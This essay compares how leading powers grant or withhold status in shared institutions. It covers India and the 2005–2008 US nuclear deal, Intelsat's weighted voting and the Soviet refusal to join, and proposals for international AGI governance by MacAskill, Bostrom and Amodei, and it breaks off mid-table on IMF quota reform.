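The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets a member keep its nuclear arsenal only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify as these "nuclear-weapon states". Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear trade. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament but set no deadline.

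India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to join, calling it discriminatory. China had qualified as a nuclear-weapon state with its first test in October 1964, two years after its border war with India. India did not test until 1974, which was too late to qualify, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In the terms of *Ascending Order*, the leading group was closed, because no newcomer could enter it, however powerful or well behaved.

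*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2010), a report for Congress, describes the embargo that followed India's 1974 nuclear test. India called the explosion "peaceful", but the plutonium came from a research reactor for which the United States had supplied heavy water. The United States responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. In 1978 Congress banned nuclear exports to any state, other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. The United States stopped supplying fuel to the two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, after 1980. France supplied them until 1995, followed by China and then Russia, which suspended deliveries in 2004 after other members of the group objected.

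In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, which made the two classes permanent. India carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the Indian tests mainly on grounds of security. He argued that India lay between two nuclear powers, one of which was helping the other, and that no ally's nuclear umbrella covered it. He also objected to the ranking itself. He asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for Western countries, and called the double standard "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

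He added that being a nuclear-weapons state was an objective reality, not "a status for others to grant". India did have the bombs, but the treatment he was complaining about depended entirely on other governments, which condemned the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traced the tests both to a new consensus that India's security required nuclear weapons and to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition".

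### The joint statement of July 2005

President George W. Bush's administration wanted India as a partner. In March 2005 a State Department official said its goal was "to help India become a major world power in the 21st century" (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Officials denied that they were courting India as a counterweight to China. But Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, had written during the 2000 election campaign that Washington should pay closer attention to India because China did (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*).

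Recognising India was an unusually easy choice for an established power, because a stronger India threatened no important American interest and might divert an American competitor's attention. Recognising a rival is harder because it raises the standing of the country a government is trying to stay ahead of.

Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh met in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush called India a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should acquire "the same benefits and advantages as other such states". Singh replied that India would accept the same responsibilities as other leading countries with such technology, "such as the United States".

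The treaty has no such category. The phrase placed India beside the United States without calling it a nuclear-weapon state, which Washington could not do without contradicting the treaty's definition. Nicholas Burns, the under secretary of state responsible for the deal, told reporters the next day that "we are not recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state". *US recognises India as nuclear state* (Dua 2005) gave Indian readers the opposite message. In Pakistan, Farooq's *Joining the Club* said the statement gave India "virtual nuclear weapons status". The wording let both governments save face, since each could offer the interpretation its own public preferred.

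Bush promised that he would ask Congress to change American law and would persuade other suppliers to change their rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection. Several of his other promises, such as keeping the moratorium on testing that India had announced in 1998, only continued existing policy. He also promised that India would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which Washington had used to stop the Russian engine deal.

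Neither side wanted to move first. Singh told parliament that the restrictions on India had to be lifted before the inspectors came in, while Burns said American companies could trade with India once it had taken its steps.

### Fourteen reactors out of twenty-two

India published its plan for separating its civilian and military nuclear programmes in March 2006. The plan, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), listed 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, not counting experimental ones. India offered to open 14 of them to inspection by 2014.

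| Power reactors | Number |
|---|---|
| Already under inspection, at Tarapur and in Rajasthan | 4 |
| Under construction at Kudankulam, with Russian help | 2 |
| Indian-built, newly offered for inspection | 8 |
| Outside inspection | 8 |

The reactors under inspection would account for 65 per cent of capacity instead of 19. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the deal added only eight reactors to inspections, because the two at Kudankulam would have been inspected anyway. India also kept out its two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes, and kept the sole right to decide which future reactors were civilian. It agreed that in 2010 it would shut down the research reactor that had supplied plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

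In return, the United States offered India several protections against another fuel cut-off like the one at Tarapur. It would write supply assurances into the bilateral agreement, help India negotiate a fuel agreement with the IAEA and support an Indian fuel reserve. If supplies still failed, it would join India in convening a group of friendly supplier countries, including Russia, France and Britain. India accepted permanent inspection of its civilian reactors on the basis of these assurances, but kept the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if the fuel stopped.

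Chari concluded in *The Indo-US Subsidiary Deal* that India had secured its interests without conceding very much. The plan was indeed a weak limit on weapons, because India could still make plutonium in the eight excluded reactors and the breeders. But it did commit India to permanent inspection of reactors it had built itself.

### Congress and the price of recognition

The Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, let the president exempt India from parts of American nuclear export law. The House had approved the final text by 330 to 59 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2007). The act set seven conditions, including a credible separation plan, an inspection agreement with the IAEA and a consensus decision by the suppliers' group.

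Some members of Congress wanted closer relations with India but doubted that nuclear trade was the way to get them. Representative Jim Leach suggested that Washington instead support a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council. This would have given India status without supplying nuclear fuel or damaging the non-proliferation rules. When senators asked Burns a similar question, he said that India itself had made nuclear cooperation the central issue. India had also asked for the Security Council seat, but Singh had to tell parliament in July 2005 that the United States would not endorse it.

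### The confidence vote, and what Indians wanted

The agreement nearly brought down the Indian government. Singh's coalition lacked a majority and relied on communist and other left-wing parties, which withdrew their support in July 2008 as he prepared to take the inspection agreement to the IAEA's board. He called a confidence vote. Both sides courted small parties, and the government renamed an airport after the father of one wavering member. Members jailed for murder and extortion were released for a few days to vote, according to The Irish Times' *Indian government wins confidence vote*. On 22 July the government won by 275 votes to 256, with 10 abstentions.

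India's nuclear establishment wanted the agreement mainly for fuel. India has little domestic uranium, and soon after the joint statement an unnamed official told the BBC that "we were desperate" and that there was only enough fuel to last until the end of 2006. Foreign Policy In Focus quoted this as evidence that the Department of Atomic Energy had planned badly. The department needed imports to keep its reactors running, but it also wanted to protect its weapons programme, and the exclusion of the breeders met that concern.

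Singh defended the deal as a source of both fuel and international standing. In the *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament on his Visit* (2005), he said India had an "urgent necessity" to produce more nuclear power and needed foreign fuel and reactors to do it. He also said that the deal secured "the principle of non-discrimination" and that India would never accept discrimination. He told members twice that nothing in it limited the weapons programme. After the confidence vote, he said India was ready to take its "rightful place in the comity of nations", according to the research institute IDSA.

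The left-wing parties objected that the deal would make India's security and energy policies dependent on the United States. Recognition from Washington was unlikely to win them over, because they feared closeness to Washington. Singh complained that they had wanted a veto over every step of the negotiations (Katyal and Tandon, 2008, *Manmohan govt wins trust vote, N-deal can move on*).

The main opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party, had ordered the 1998 tests and cared about India's rank at least as much as Singh did. But its leader in the lower house, L. K. Advani, argued in a prepared speech, published by Outlook India (2008), that the deal asked India to accept "an inferior position in the world order". Another test would end the agreement and lead to punishment, so in his view India would be giving up a freedom that the five recognised powers had used hundreds of times. He wanted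 a partnership with the United States, but "on equal terms". He also doubted the material benefit, citing experts who expected nuclear power's share of electricity to rise from 3 per cent to no more than 6 to 8 per cent in 25 years.

Singh thus saw the agreement as proof of India's equality, while Advani saw it as proof of subordination. Their disagreement had a real basis, because India had gained equal access to nuclear trade but still lacked the legal right to nuclear weapons that the five powers held. As an opposition leader, Advani also had an obvious interest in finding fault, and his own party had begun the talks with Washington when it was in power.

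It is hard to say how much the recognition itself contributed, because the 2005 offer also changed the material terms. Since 1968, India could have had all the fuel it wanted by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty without weapons, and it had refused. Now it could have the fuel and keep its weapons. A government that cared only about security and electricity would have had good reason to accept. The language of equality probably mattered most at home, where it helped Singh defend inspections as something India had volunteered for.

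### The suppliers' waiver

The 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Vienna on 4–6 September 2008. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have stopped the deal. Six governments objected openly, and WILPF (2008), a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming them into agreement.

The decision, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734* (2008), allows members to sell India nuclear goods for use in inspected civilian facilities. It cites "the energy needs of India" and lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken", but does not repeat Bush's phrase about a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology. It also notes India's continuing moratorium on testing and provides for members to consult if circumstances require it. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that the decision does not directly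 mention future Indian tests. Objecting governments could therefore believe that a test would end the trade, while India could deny that it had accepted a ban.

In the *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh welcomed the waiver as recognition of India's "status as a state with advanced nuclear technology". That phrase came from his joint statement with Bush, not from the waiver. Evidently India's government found enough recognition in the exemption itself and did not need the waiver to include the compliment. The *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), which announced the same decision that day, put energy and development first.

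Congress approved the bilateral agreement within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It took effect on 6 December 2008.

### Did the exception weaken the treaty?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Some 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly in return for civilian nuclear trade, which India could now have while keeping its weapons. Critics also feared that imported uranium would help India make bombs, because each tonne it bought for inspected reactors would free a tonne of its own uranium for uninspected ones.

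The treaty does not explicitly forbid nuclear trade with outsiders, as Kerr notes, so WILPF overstated in claiming that the waiver broke the treaty's rules. But the waiver clearly went against a principle that the treaty's members had agreed to in 1995, that outsiders should not be eligible for the same help as members in good standing.

The Bush administration replied that decades of isolation had not disarmed India and that its record on nuclear exports was good. In November 2005 an administration official told Congress that the deal would prove "a win for nonproliferation", in testimony reproduced in Scoop's *Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, also welcomed the deal. Burns had called India's non-proliferation record "exceptional", although the administration had sanctioned Indian organisations six times. But the defenders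 were right that India already had nuclear weapons and was not going to give them up, so the realistic alternative to inspecting 14 reactors was to inspect six. They could also argue that a government short of uranium would probably have supplied its weapons programme first and let power stations stand idle.

Supporters also hoped that India would become an ally against proliferation elsewhere. In September 2005, India voted with the United States at the IAEA to find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, despite protests at home. It then explained its vote by saying that it did not agree with the finding.

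A harder problem was how to treat the next country that wanted similar terms. On 25 July 2005, a week after the joint statement, Pakistan asked for wider nuclear cooperation with the United States and other suppliers. Burns answered that the United States would have individual relationships with the two countries. The United States had a strong case for treating Pakistan differently, because Pakistan's leading weapons scientist, A. Q. Khan, had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But it had made an exception for a named country instead of setting conditions that any country could meet. This made it easier to refuse Pakistan, but gave Pakistan no reason to improve its conduct in the hope of earning the same terms.

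China meanwhile built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 covered them. The two countries had cooperated for decades, so the Indian waiver helped them justify the reactors more than it motivated them to build more.

### A customer without a vote

The waiver obliged India to follow the suppliers' guidelines. The group's chairman consults India about proposed changes, but only the members decide on them. President Obama backed full Indian membership in 2010, and India applied in May 2016. Pakistan applied a week later. China blocked India's application, arguing that the group should first agree on how to treat any country outside the treaty, a rule that would also open a path for Pakistan. China had let the waiver through in 2008, but membership would give India more power, because a new member could use the consensus rule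 to keep others out.

Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the three other main export-control groups, including the Missile Technology Control Regime. China could not object because it belongs to none of them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still has not admitted India. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

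India got its fuel mostly from countries other than the United States. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, before the US Senate had voted, and the French company Areva contracted that December to supply 300 tonnes of uranium. Russia and Kazakhstan also agreed to supply fuel. Indian reactors had been running at roughly half their capacity for lack of uranium, and within four years they were running at about 80 per cent.

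American companies did much worse, and none has completed a reactor in India since the agreement. In 2008 India told Washington that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, more than twice its nuclear capacity at the time. But in 2010 its parliament passed a law that made suppliers, as well as operators, liable for accidents. Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, and few politicians wanted to shield foreign firms. American companies refused to build on those terms. Nuclear power still supplies only about 3 per cent of India's electricity, the share Advani gave in 2008.

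In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which changed the liability rules. The act also allows private companies and joint ventures to build and own nuclear plants (The New Indian Express, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*, 2026). In July 2026 a senior American official pointed to new openings for American firms (Pandey, *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official*, 2026). In August those firms were still preparing comments on the draft regulations.

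They will also compete with Russia's state nuclear company, which has offered India both large and small reactors to support its goal of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047 (Hindustan Times, *Russia’s Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India’s 100 GW nuclear goal*, 2026). Days after that offer, the Indian power minister and the American energy secretary met in Houston to discuss a nuclear roadmap (Business Standard, *Power minister discusses nuclear roadmap, AI power infrastructure with US*, 2026).

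## Intelsat and the AGI project modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was the consortium that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States dominated the technology but offered other countries ownership and votes in the consortium, whereas the nuclear suppliers later let India trade under their rules without a vote on them. America's allies joined Intelsat in 1964 on very unequal terms, while the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a similar organisation, in which China could buy shares, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work humans can.

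### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could put satellites into orbit without partners. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system together with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other government had signed up.

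Prestige was a major reason for Washington's offer. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind in crewed flight but ahead in communications satellites, and Kennedy accepted a plan for a global satellite network along with the Moon landing. His administration hoped the network would win over developing countries and thought that imposing an American system on them would defeat that purpose. Because the offer began as a way to gain status at the Soviet Union's expense, it was poorly suited to granting the Soviets status.

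Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares and received service, a return on their money and royalty-free use of inventions from the joint work. But the treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), excludes inventions connected with launchers. The United States was therefore sharing its satellite technology but not its rocket technology, which had obvious military uses.

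### Sixty-one votes in a hundred

Each member's votes matched its percentage share of the costs, which the negotiators set by estimated international telephone traffic. That suited the United States, the largest user. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share further because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The treaty's annex gives the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Japan 2. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, but this looks like a slip. Newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, reducing every founder's share in proportion. A 60.1 per cent share would then have fallen to 49.9, leaving the United States without a majority. A 61 per cent share could fall no lower than 50.6, close to the 50.5 per cent floor that Forethought also reports.

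On most matters a simple majority was enough, so the United States could decide alone. On fourteen listed matters, the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held.

| Decision | Votes needed in 1964 | Votes the US needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | 0 |
| Fourteen listed matters, such as budgets and large contracts | 73.5 | 12.5 |
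| Satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system, after 60 days of deadlock | 69.5 | 8.5 |

If the Europeans opposed a contract as a bloc, they could delay it for sixty days. After that, the United States could pass it with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which together held exactly the 8.5 extra votes it needed. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. In practice the governing committee made most decisions unanimously, but its members bargained knowing how a vote would go.

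Weighted voting also had supporters in Europe. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, notes that it gave Western Europe more say than most of the world, and that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model. With one vote per country, Britain would have had the same say as Vatican City, a founding member that had 0.05 votes under the weighted system.

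### The promise to renegotiate

European governments considered threatening to build their own system but realised they lacked the technology. Instead they negotiated as a bloc, and their main gain was a promise to renegotiate the terms.

In a position paper of February 1964, reproduced in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, American officials had predicted that the Europeans would press for assurances about the final organisation, perhaps as a condition of letting Comsat manage the system at first. They also noted that American bargaining power might be strongest in the early years. Because both sides expected Europe's bargaining position to improve with time, the United States could take control initially and make concessions later.

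The 1964 agreement was therefore explicitly interim. It required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference soon afterwards, so that new rules could take effect by 1970. Whatever form those rules took, all members were to have a chance to help set general policy.

The promise was weakened by the fact that the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by letting the talks drag on. The talks did run three years late, but the agreements that took effect in February 1973 greatly reduced American power. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the country used the system, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

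By then the United States had what it most wanted from its years of control. It had chosen the type of satellite, and the system had reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States also depended on other governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, so it could not ignore their wishes. The allies probably signed in 1964 mainly because they had no better alternative. The promise made it easier for them to accept a low share, since they expected their position to improve.

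### Half a vote for the Soviet Union

The United States invited the Soviet Union too, but timed the talks carefully. It proposed them in February 1963, and the Soviet government accepted a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, then recommended waiting until June, by which time he expected negotiations with the Europeans to have advanced so far that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal".

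The American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva on 15 June 1964, two months before the signing. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records that the Soviet side called the plan discriminatory and asked why it gave so much weight to telephone traffic and so little to television. The Americans ended by explaining why the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. Their explanation was reasonable, but they were presenting a nearly finished plan to the state that had launched the first satellite.

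The CIA's secret memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972) estimated that the Soviet Union would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes if it had joined Intelsat, less than Sweden's 0.7 per cent. Intelsat's committee gave seats only to members with at least 1.5 per cent, alone or as a group, so the Soviet Union, despite being a superpower, would have had to share a representative with other countries.

The memorandum lists this voting system first among three Soviet objections. The second was Intelsat's goal of a single global commercial system, which Soviet officials saw as hostile to their Molniya satellites. The third was that Intelsat admitted only members of the International Telecommunication Union, a rule that excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China, but the government on Taiwan signed the Intelsat agreement as the Republic of China.

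The Soviet Union launched its first Molniya satellite in April 1965. Security is a good explanation for why it wanted its own satellites, since it could hardly send sensitive traffic through a network that an American company managed. In 1964 the Pentagon was even negotiating to use about half of the planned system's capacity, which European governments considered a political "non-starter". But a country could belong to Intelsat and still have military satellites, as the United States did.

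Joining was awkward for Moscow, which was denouncing Intelsat as a capitalist venture and would have had to accept the exclusion of its allies. But it was willing to use Intelsat's satellites. When the two superpowers upgraded their emergency hotline, the Soviet Union agreed to build a ground station for the satellites, under an agreement drafted so that it would not have to deal formally with Intelsat. *Soviet Space Programs: 1981–87*, a report for the US Senate excerpted in *Soviet Space Cooperation*, says that Moscow discussed membership in 1985 but signed only a memorandum as a user without ownership.

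The cost of joining can't have been the obstacle. The Soviet share would have been about one million dollars, or 0.5 per cent of an estimated 200 million, and the Soviet Union soon agreed to pay twice that every year for equal standing at IIASA. Status therefore probably explains the refusal to join in 1964 better than ideology does. Status is a less convincing explanation for the 1980s, when the Soviet Union still did not join although the 1973 rules had capped the American vote. By then it could buy the service without becoming a member, and most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. Nobody offered it a founding role, so we can't know whether one would have brought it in, but it would almost certainly have kept Molniya in any case.

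### One nation, one vote

Intelsat denied the Soviet Union the rank it wanted, so the Soviet Union proposed a parallel institution, Intersputnik. It and seven allies presented a draft to a United Nations conference in Vienna in August 1968. The draft gave every country one vote, a provision the CIA thought Moscow intended to attract attention. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the draft's sponsors, the same month.

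Nine communist countries signed the final Intersputnik agreement in November 1971. By May 1972, Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites, while the Soviet Union was still testing a prototype for Intersputnik. The equality among Intersputnik's members was mostly formal, since the other eight could outvote the Soviet Union, but the organization was based in Moscow and only the Soviet Union could build and launch its satellites. By 1995, a planned reform of Intersputnik seemed likely to include weighted voting.

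### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's plan and a draft treaty in plain English. Members would develop AGI together and forbid the largest AI training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The draft sets the limit at 10²⁷ computing operations. MacAskill wants a monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants several governments to share control so that no single country can use AGI to dominate the rest.

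The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Votes follow equity, which the draft divides as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
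| Non-founding members, buying in stages | 23% |

China could join as a non-founding member by buying equity. It could also stay outside in good standing if it stopped large training runs and did not attack members. It would then get restricted access to the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10 per cent of equity held in reserve. Half of that reserve is divided equally among countries and half by population, so China would get slightly less than 1 per cent of the total equity. If China refused both options, members would end all AI-related trade with it.

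Besides giving founders votes, the project would give their leaders access to kill switches in its data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. MacAskill designed these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but China would have no such protection.

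### Could China ever block a decision?

Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a simple majority of vote share, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, so opponents need more than 33.3 per cent of the votes to block one. Major decisions include which company builds AGI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

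The table assumes, generously, that China buys all the equity open to non-founders, that all equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares.

| Opponents of a major decision | Votes against | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| China alone | 23% | No |
| China and all countries in good standing | 33% | No |
| China and five of the eight smaller founders | 32.4% | No |
| China and six of the eight smaller founders | 34.3% | Yes |

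The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the vote, just over the two-thirds they need to pass a decision. As long as they agree, China cannot block them, even if it buys every available share and the rest of the world votes with it. To stop a decision, it would have to win over some of America's close allies.

China might get less than 23 per cent, because other countries and large companies could buy from the same pool. Companies get no votes, and the draft does not specify whether the remaining shares would count for more. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing can vote without joining. If only members' shares count, the United States would start with 52 votes out of 67, or 78 per cent. It could then make major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

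MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard, a requirement that two-thirds of the founding members agree. Any four founders acting together could then block the United States. The draft treaty omits this requirement, which would not help China in any case because China is not a founder.

A large holding would still give China some bargaining power. The United States has 52 points and needs about 14.7 more for a major decision, and its fellow founders have 15. If they objected, it could turn to China, whose 23 points would bring the total to 75. Like a large minority shareholder, China would have influence whenever the founders disagreed, but no guaranteed protection for its own interests.

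It would pay $230 billion for that influence, which is 23 per cent of the trillion dollars MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade. The founders could also change the terms, because amending the treaty, refusing an applicant and deciding whether a country is in good standing are all major decisions.

Raising the threshold to 80 per cent would give China a veto if it held more than 20 per cent, even without founding status. But China could then stop the project from deploying AGI, and Congress would be very unlikely to accept that.

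### Taiwan's place on the list

MacAskill leaves Taiwan off his list of founding members to make China more likely to join, although Taiwan meets his own test of importance to the chip supply. Forethought calls both TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, irreplaceable suppliers for now, and MacAskill's list includes the Netherlands.

The draft invites "Chinese Taipei" to join later and describes possible members as "economic areas (primarily countries)". This face-saving wording has a good precedent, since China is already a member of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC alongside Chinese Taipei. The wording removes one Chinese reason to refuse, but it doesn't raise China's rank, and China would still be in the same class of member as Taiwan, below New Zealand.

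Taiwan would lose a founder's access to the kill switches and the encrypted weights. The project would still need Taiwan's chips, so a Taiwanese government might reasonably ask for more.

### A less valuable promise

MacAskill also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. The treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In principle, a country that accepted a low place now could hope for a better one later.

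In 1964, America's allies could expect its lead to shrink, but AGI might widen the American lead, because AI that speeds up research would help the project's leading member most. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to grow. The timing is also worse for the junior partners. Five years after AGI, the project might already have built systems far more capable than people and decided what values to give them, so a larger vote could come too late to matter much.

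### Buying shares in a company

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would avoid most of this treaty-making. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors all over the world. Foreign governments, including America's strategic rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own shares will have less reason to race or commit sabotage.

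He suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the third could go to founding parties. Suppose a company has 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third. A rival that bought 200 of the first class would own 20 per cent of the company but have only 1.7 per cent of the votes.

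A share purchase has some advantages for a government sensitive about rank. The government does not have to sign a treaty that lists it below New Zealand, and it can present its stake as a good investment. But it would be investing in a foreign company subject to American law, and it would be in the lowest class of shareholder if it did not accept the framework.

Bostrom concedes that an intergovernmental project might seem more dignified, and that China might be more willing to close its own AGI projects for such a project than for an American company. He also doubts that shares would be enough to make rivals give up their own efforts at present, though shares might make those efforts less urgent. This modest claim is probably correct. His plan requires the rival to give up very little, so it can accept the money and keep competing.

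### Benefits and power

These offers can be divided into benefit-sharing and power-sharing. Benefit-sharing, such as giving money or monitored access to a model a generation behind the best, leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power-sharing changes that balance, for instance by giving the recipient the weights of a leading model or a veto over its deployment. The boundary is blurred, because enough money also gives the recipient power if the giver can't take it back.

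The more a leader asks a rival to give up, the less likely benefits are to be enough, because the leader can withdraw them later. A share of power would give China some protection against that. But it would require a larger concession from the United States than any title or ceremony, and it could spread dangerous technology.

Recognition can come with a share of either power or benefits. An invitation to help choose the safety tests for American models would acknowledge China's expertise without giving it control. In MacAskill's plan, the founders share power and the other members mostly share benefits, so the plan also ranks the founders above the rest. Bostrom's share classes could have the same effect.

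### Amodei's bargain

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much tougher bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep chips from the coalition's adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to other countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until it was in their interest to stop competing and take the same bargain.

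Amodei later shifted his emphasis from offering AI benefits to restricting chips. In January 2025 he argued for strict export controls to preserve an American lead, and a year later he opposed selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. This is consistent with his original plan, in which withholding chips was the first stage.

But a rival that has spent years under such controls is likely to see the eventual offer as terms of surrender. The table compares the standing each plan gives a rival.

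| Plan | Rival's title | Rival's say in major decisions | What the rival gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Ordinary member | 0.5% of votes and a shared seat | Any claim to equal rank |
| Intelsat for AGI | Non-founding member | Up to 23% of votes, no veto | Large training runs of its own |
| Open global investment | Shareholder | Perhaps 20% of shares, possibly with few votes | Very little |
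| Amodei's bargain | Late recipient of benefits | None | Competition with the democracies |

Amodei's offer gives a rival the lowest standing of the four. It also attaches an ideological condition that the Chinese Communist Party could not meet without endangering its rule.

### What Washington would accept

MacAskill defends the plan's inequality by arguing that the United States would not accept a more equal one. He leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes the United States would reject its inclusion, and he gives the United States a majority because he thinks the most likely alternative is American domination with no international control. He admits that his small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the underlying idea, which is to give other countries real influence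 over a few important decisions and let the United States run everything else. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

He is probably right about a Chinese veto. Congress will not let NASA work freely with China even on civilian spaceflight, so it would hardly give Beijing control over AGI. But his argument does not rule out lesser forms of recognition. Under his plan, a few democracies would reach an agreement with the United States before inviting others, much as Chayes arranged in 1964 for the Soviet Union to arrive late. Washington could consult China before settling the safety rules, or name it as a co-author, without giving it any extra votes.

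The plan can secure the monopoly MacAskill wants only if China also accepts it. One disadvantage he lists is that the plan is less likely than a United Nations project to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. The Europeans accepted a minor share of Intelsat when they had no satellites of their own. China has its own AI laboratories and is building its own AI organisation, so it is in a stronger position to refuse.

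## China's answer to limited seats: a development bank and an AI organisation

China has founded its own international bodies, first in finance and then in AI, in fields where the United States and its allies held the leading places. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in January 2016, while China was still waiting for the larger voting share that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had agreed to give it in 2010. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By then China had attended some Western-led meetings on AI safety and missed others. Both bodies look like reactions to exclusion, but the timing alone can't establish that, because China also had its own uses for them.

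### Waiting for Congress

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. A member's voting power depends mainly on its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund, and quotas are meant to reflect members' weight in the world economy. In 2010 China overtook Japan to become the world's second-largest economy, yet it had fewer votes than France or Britain. That December the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and give emerging economies a larger share.

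| | Votes before the reform | Votes after | Share of world output in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7% | 16.5% | 24% |
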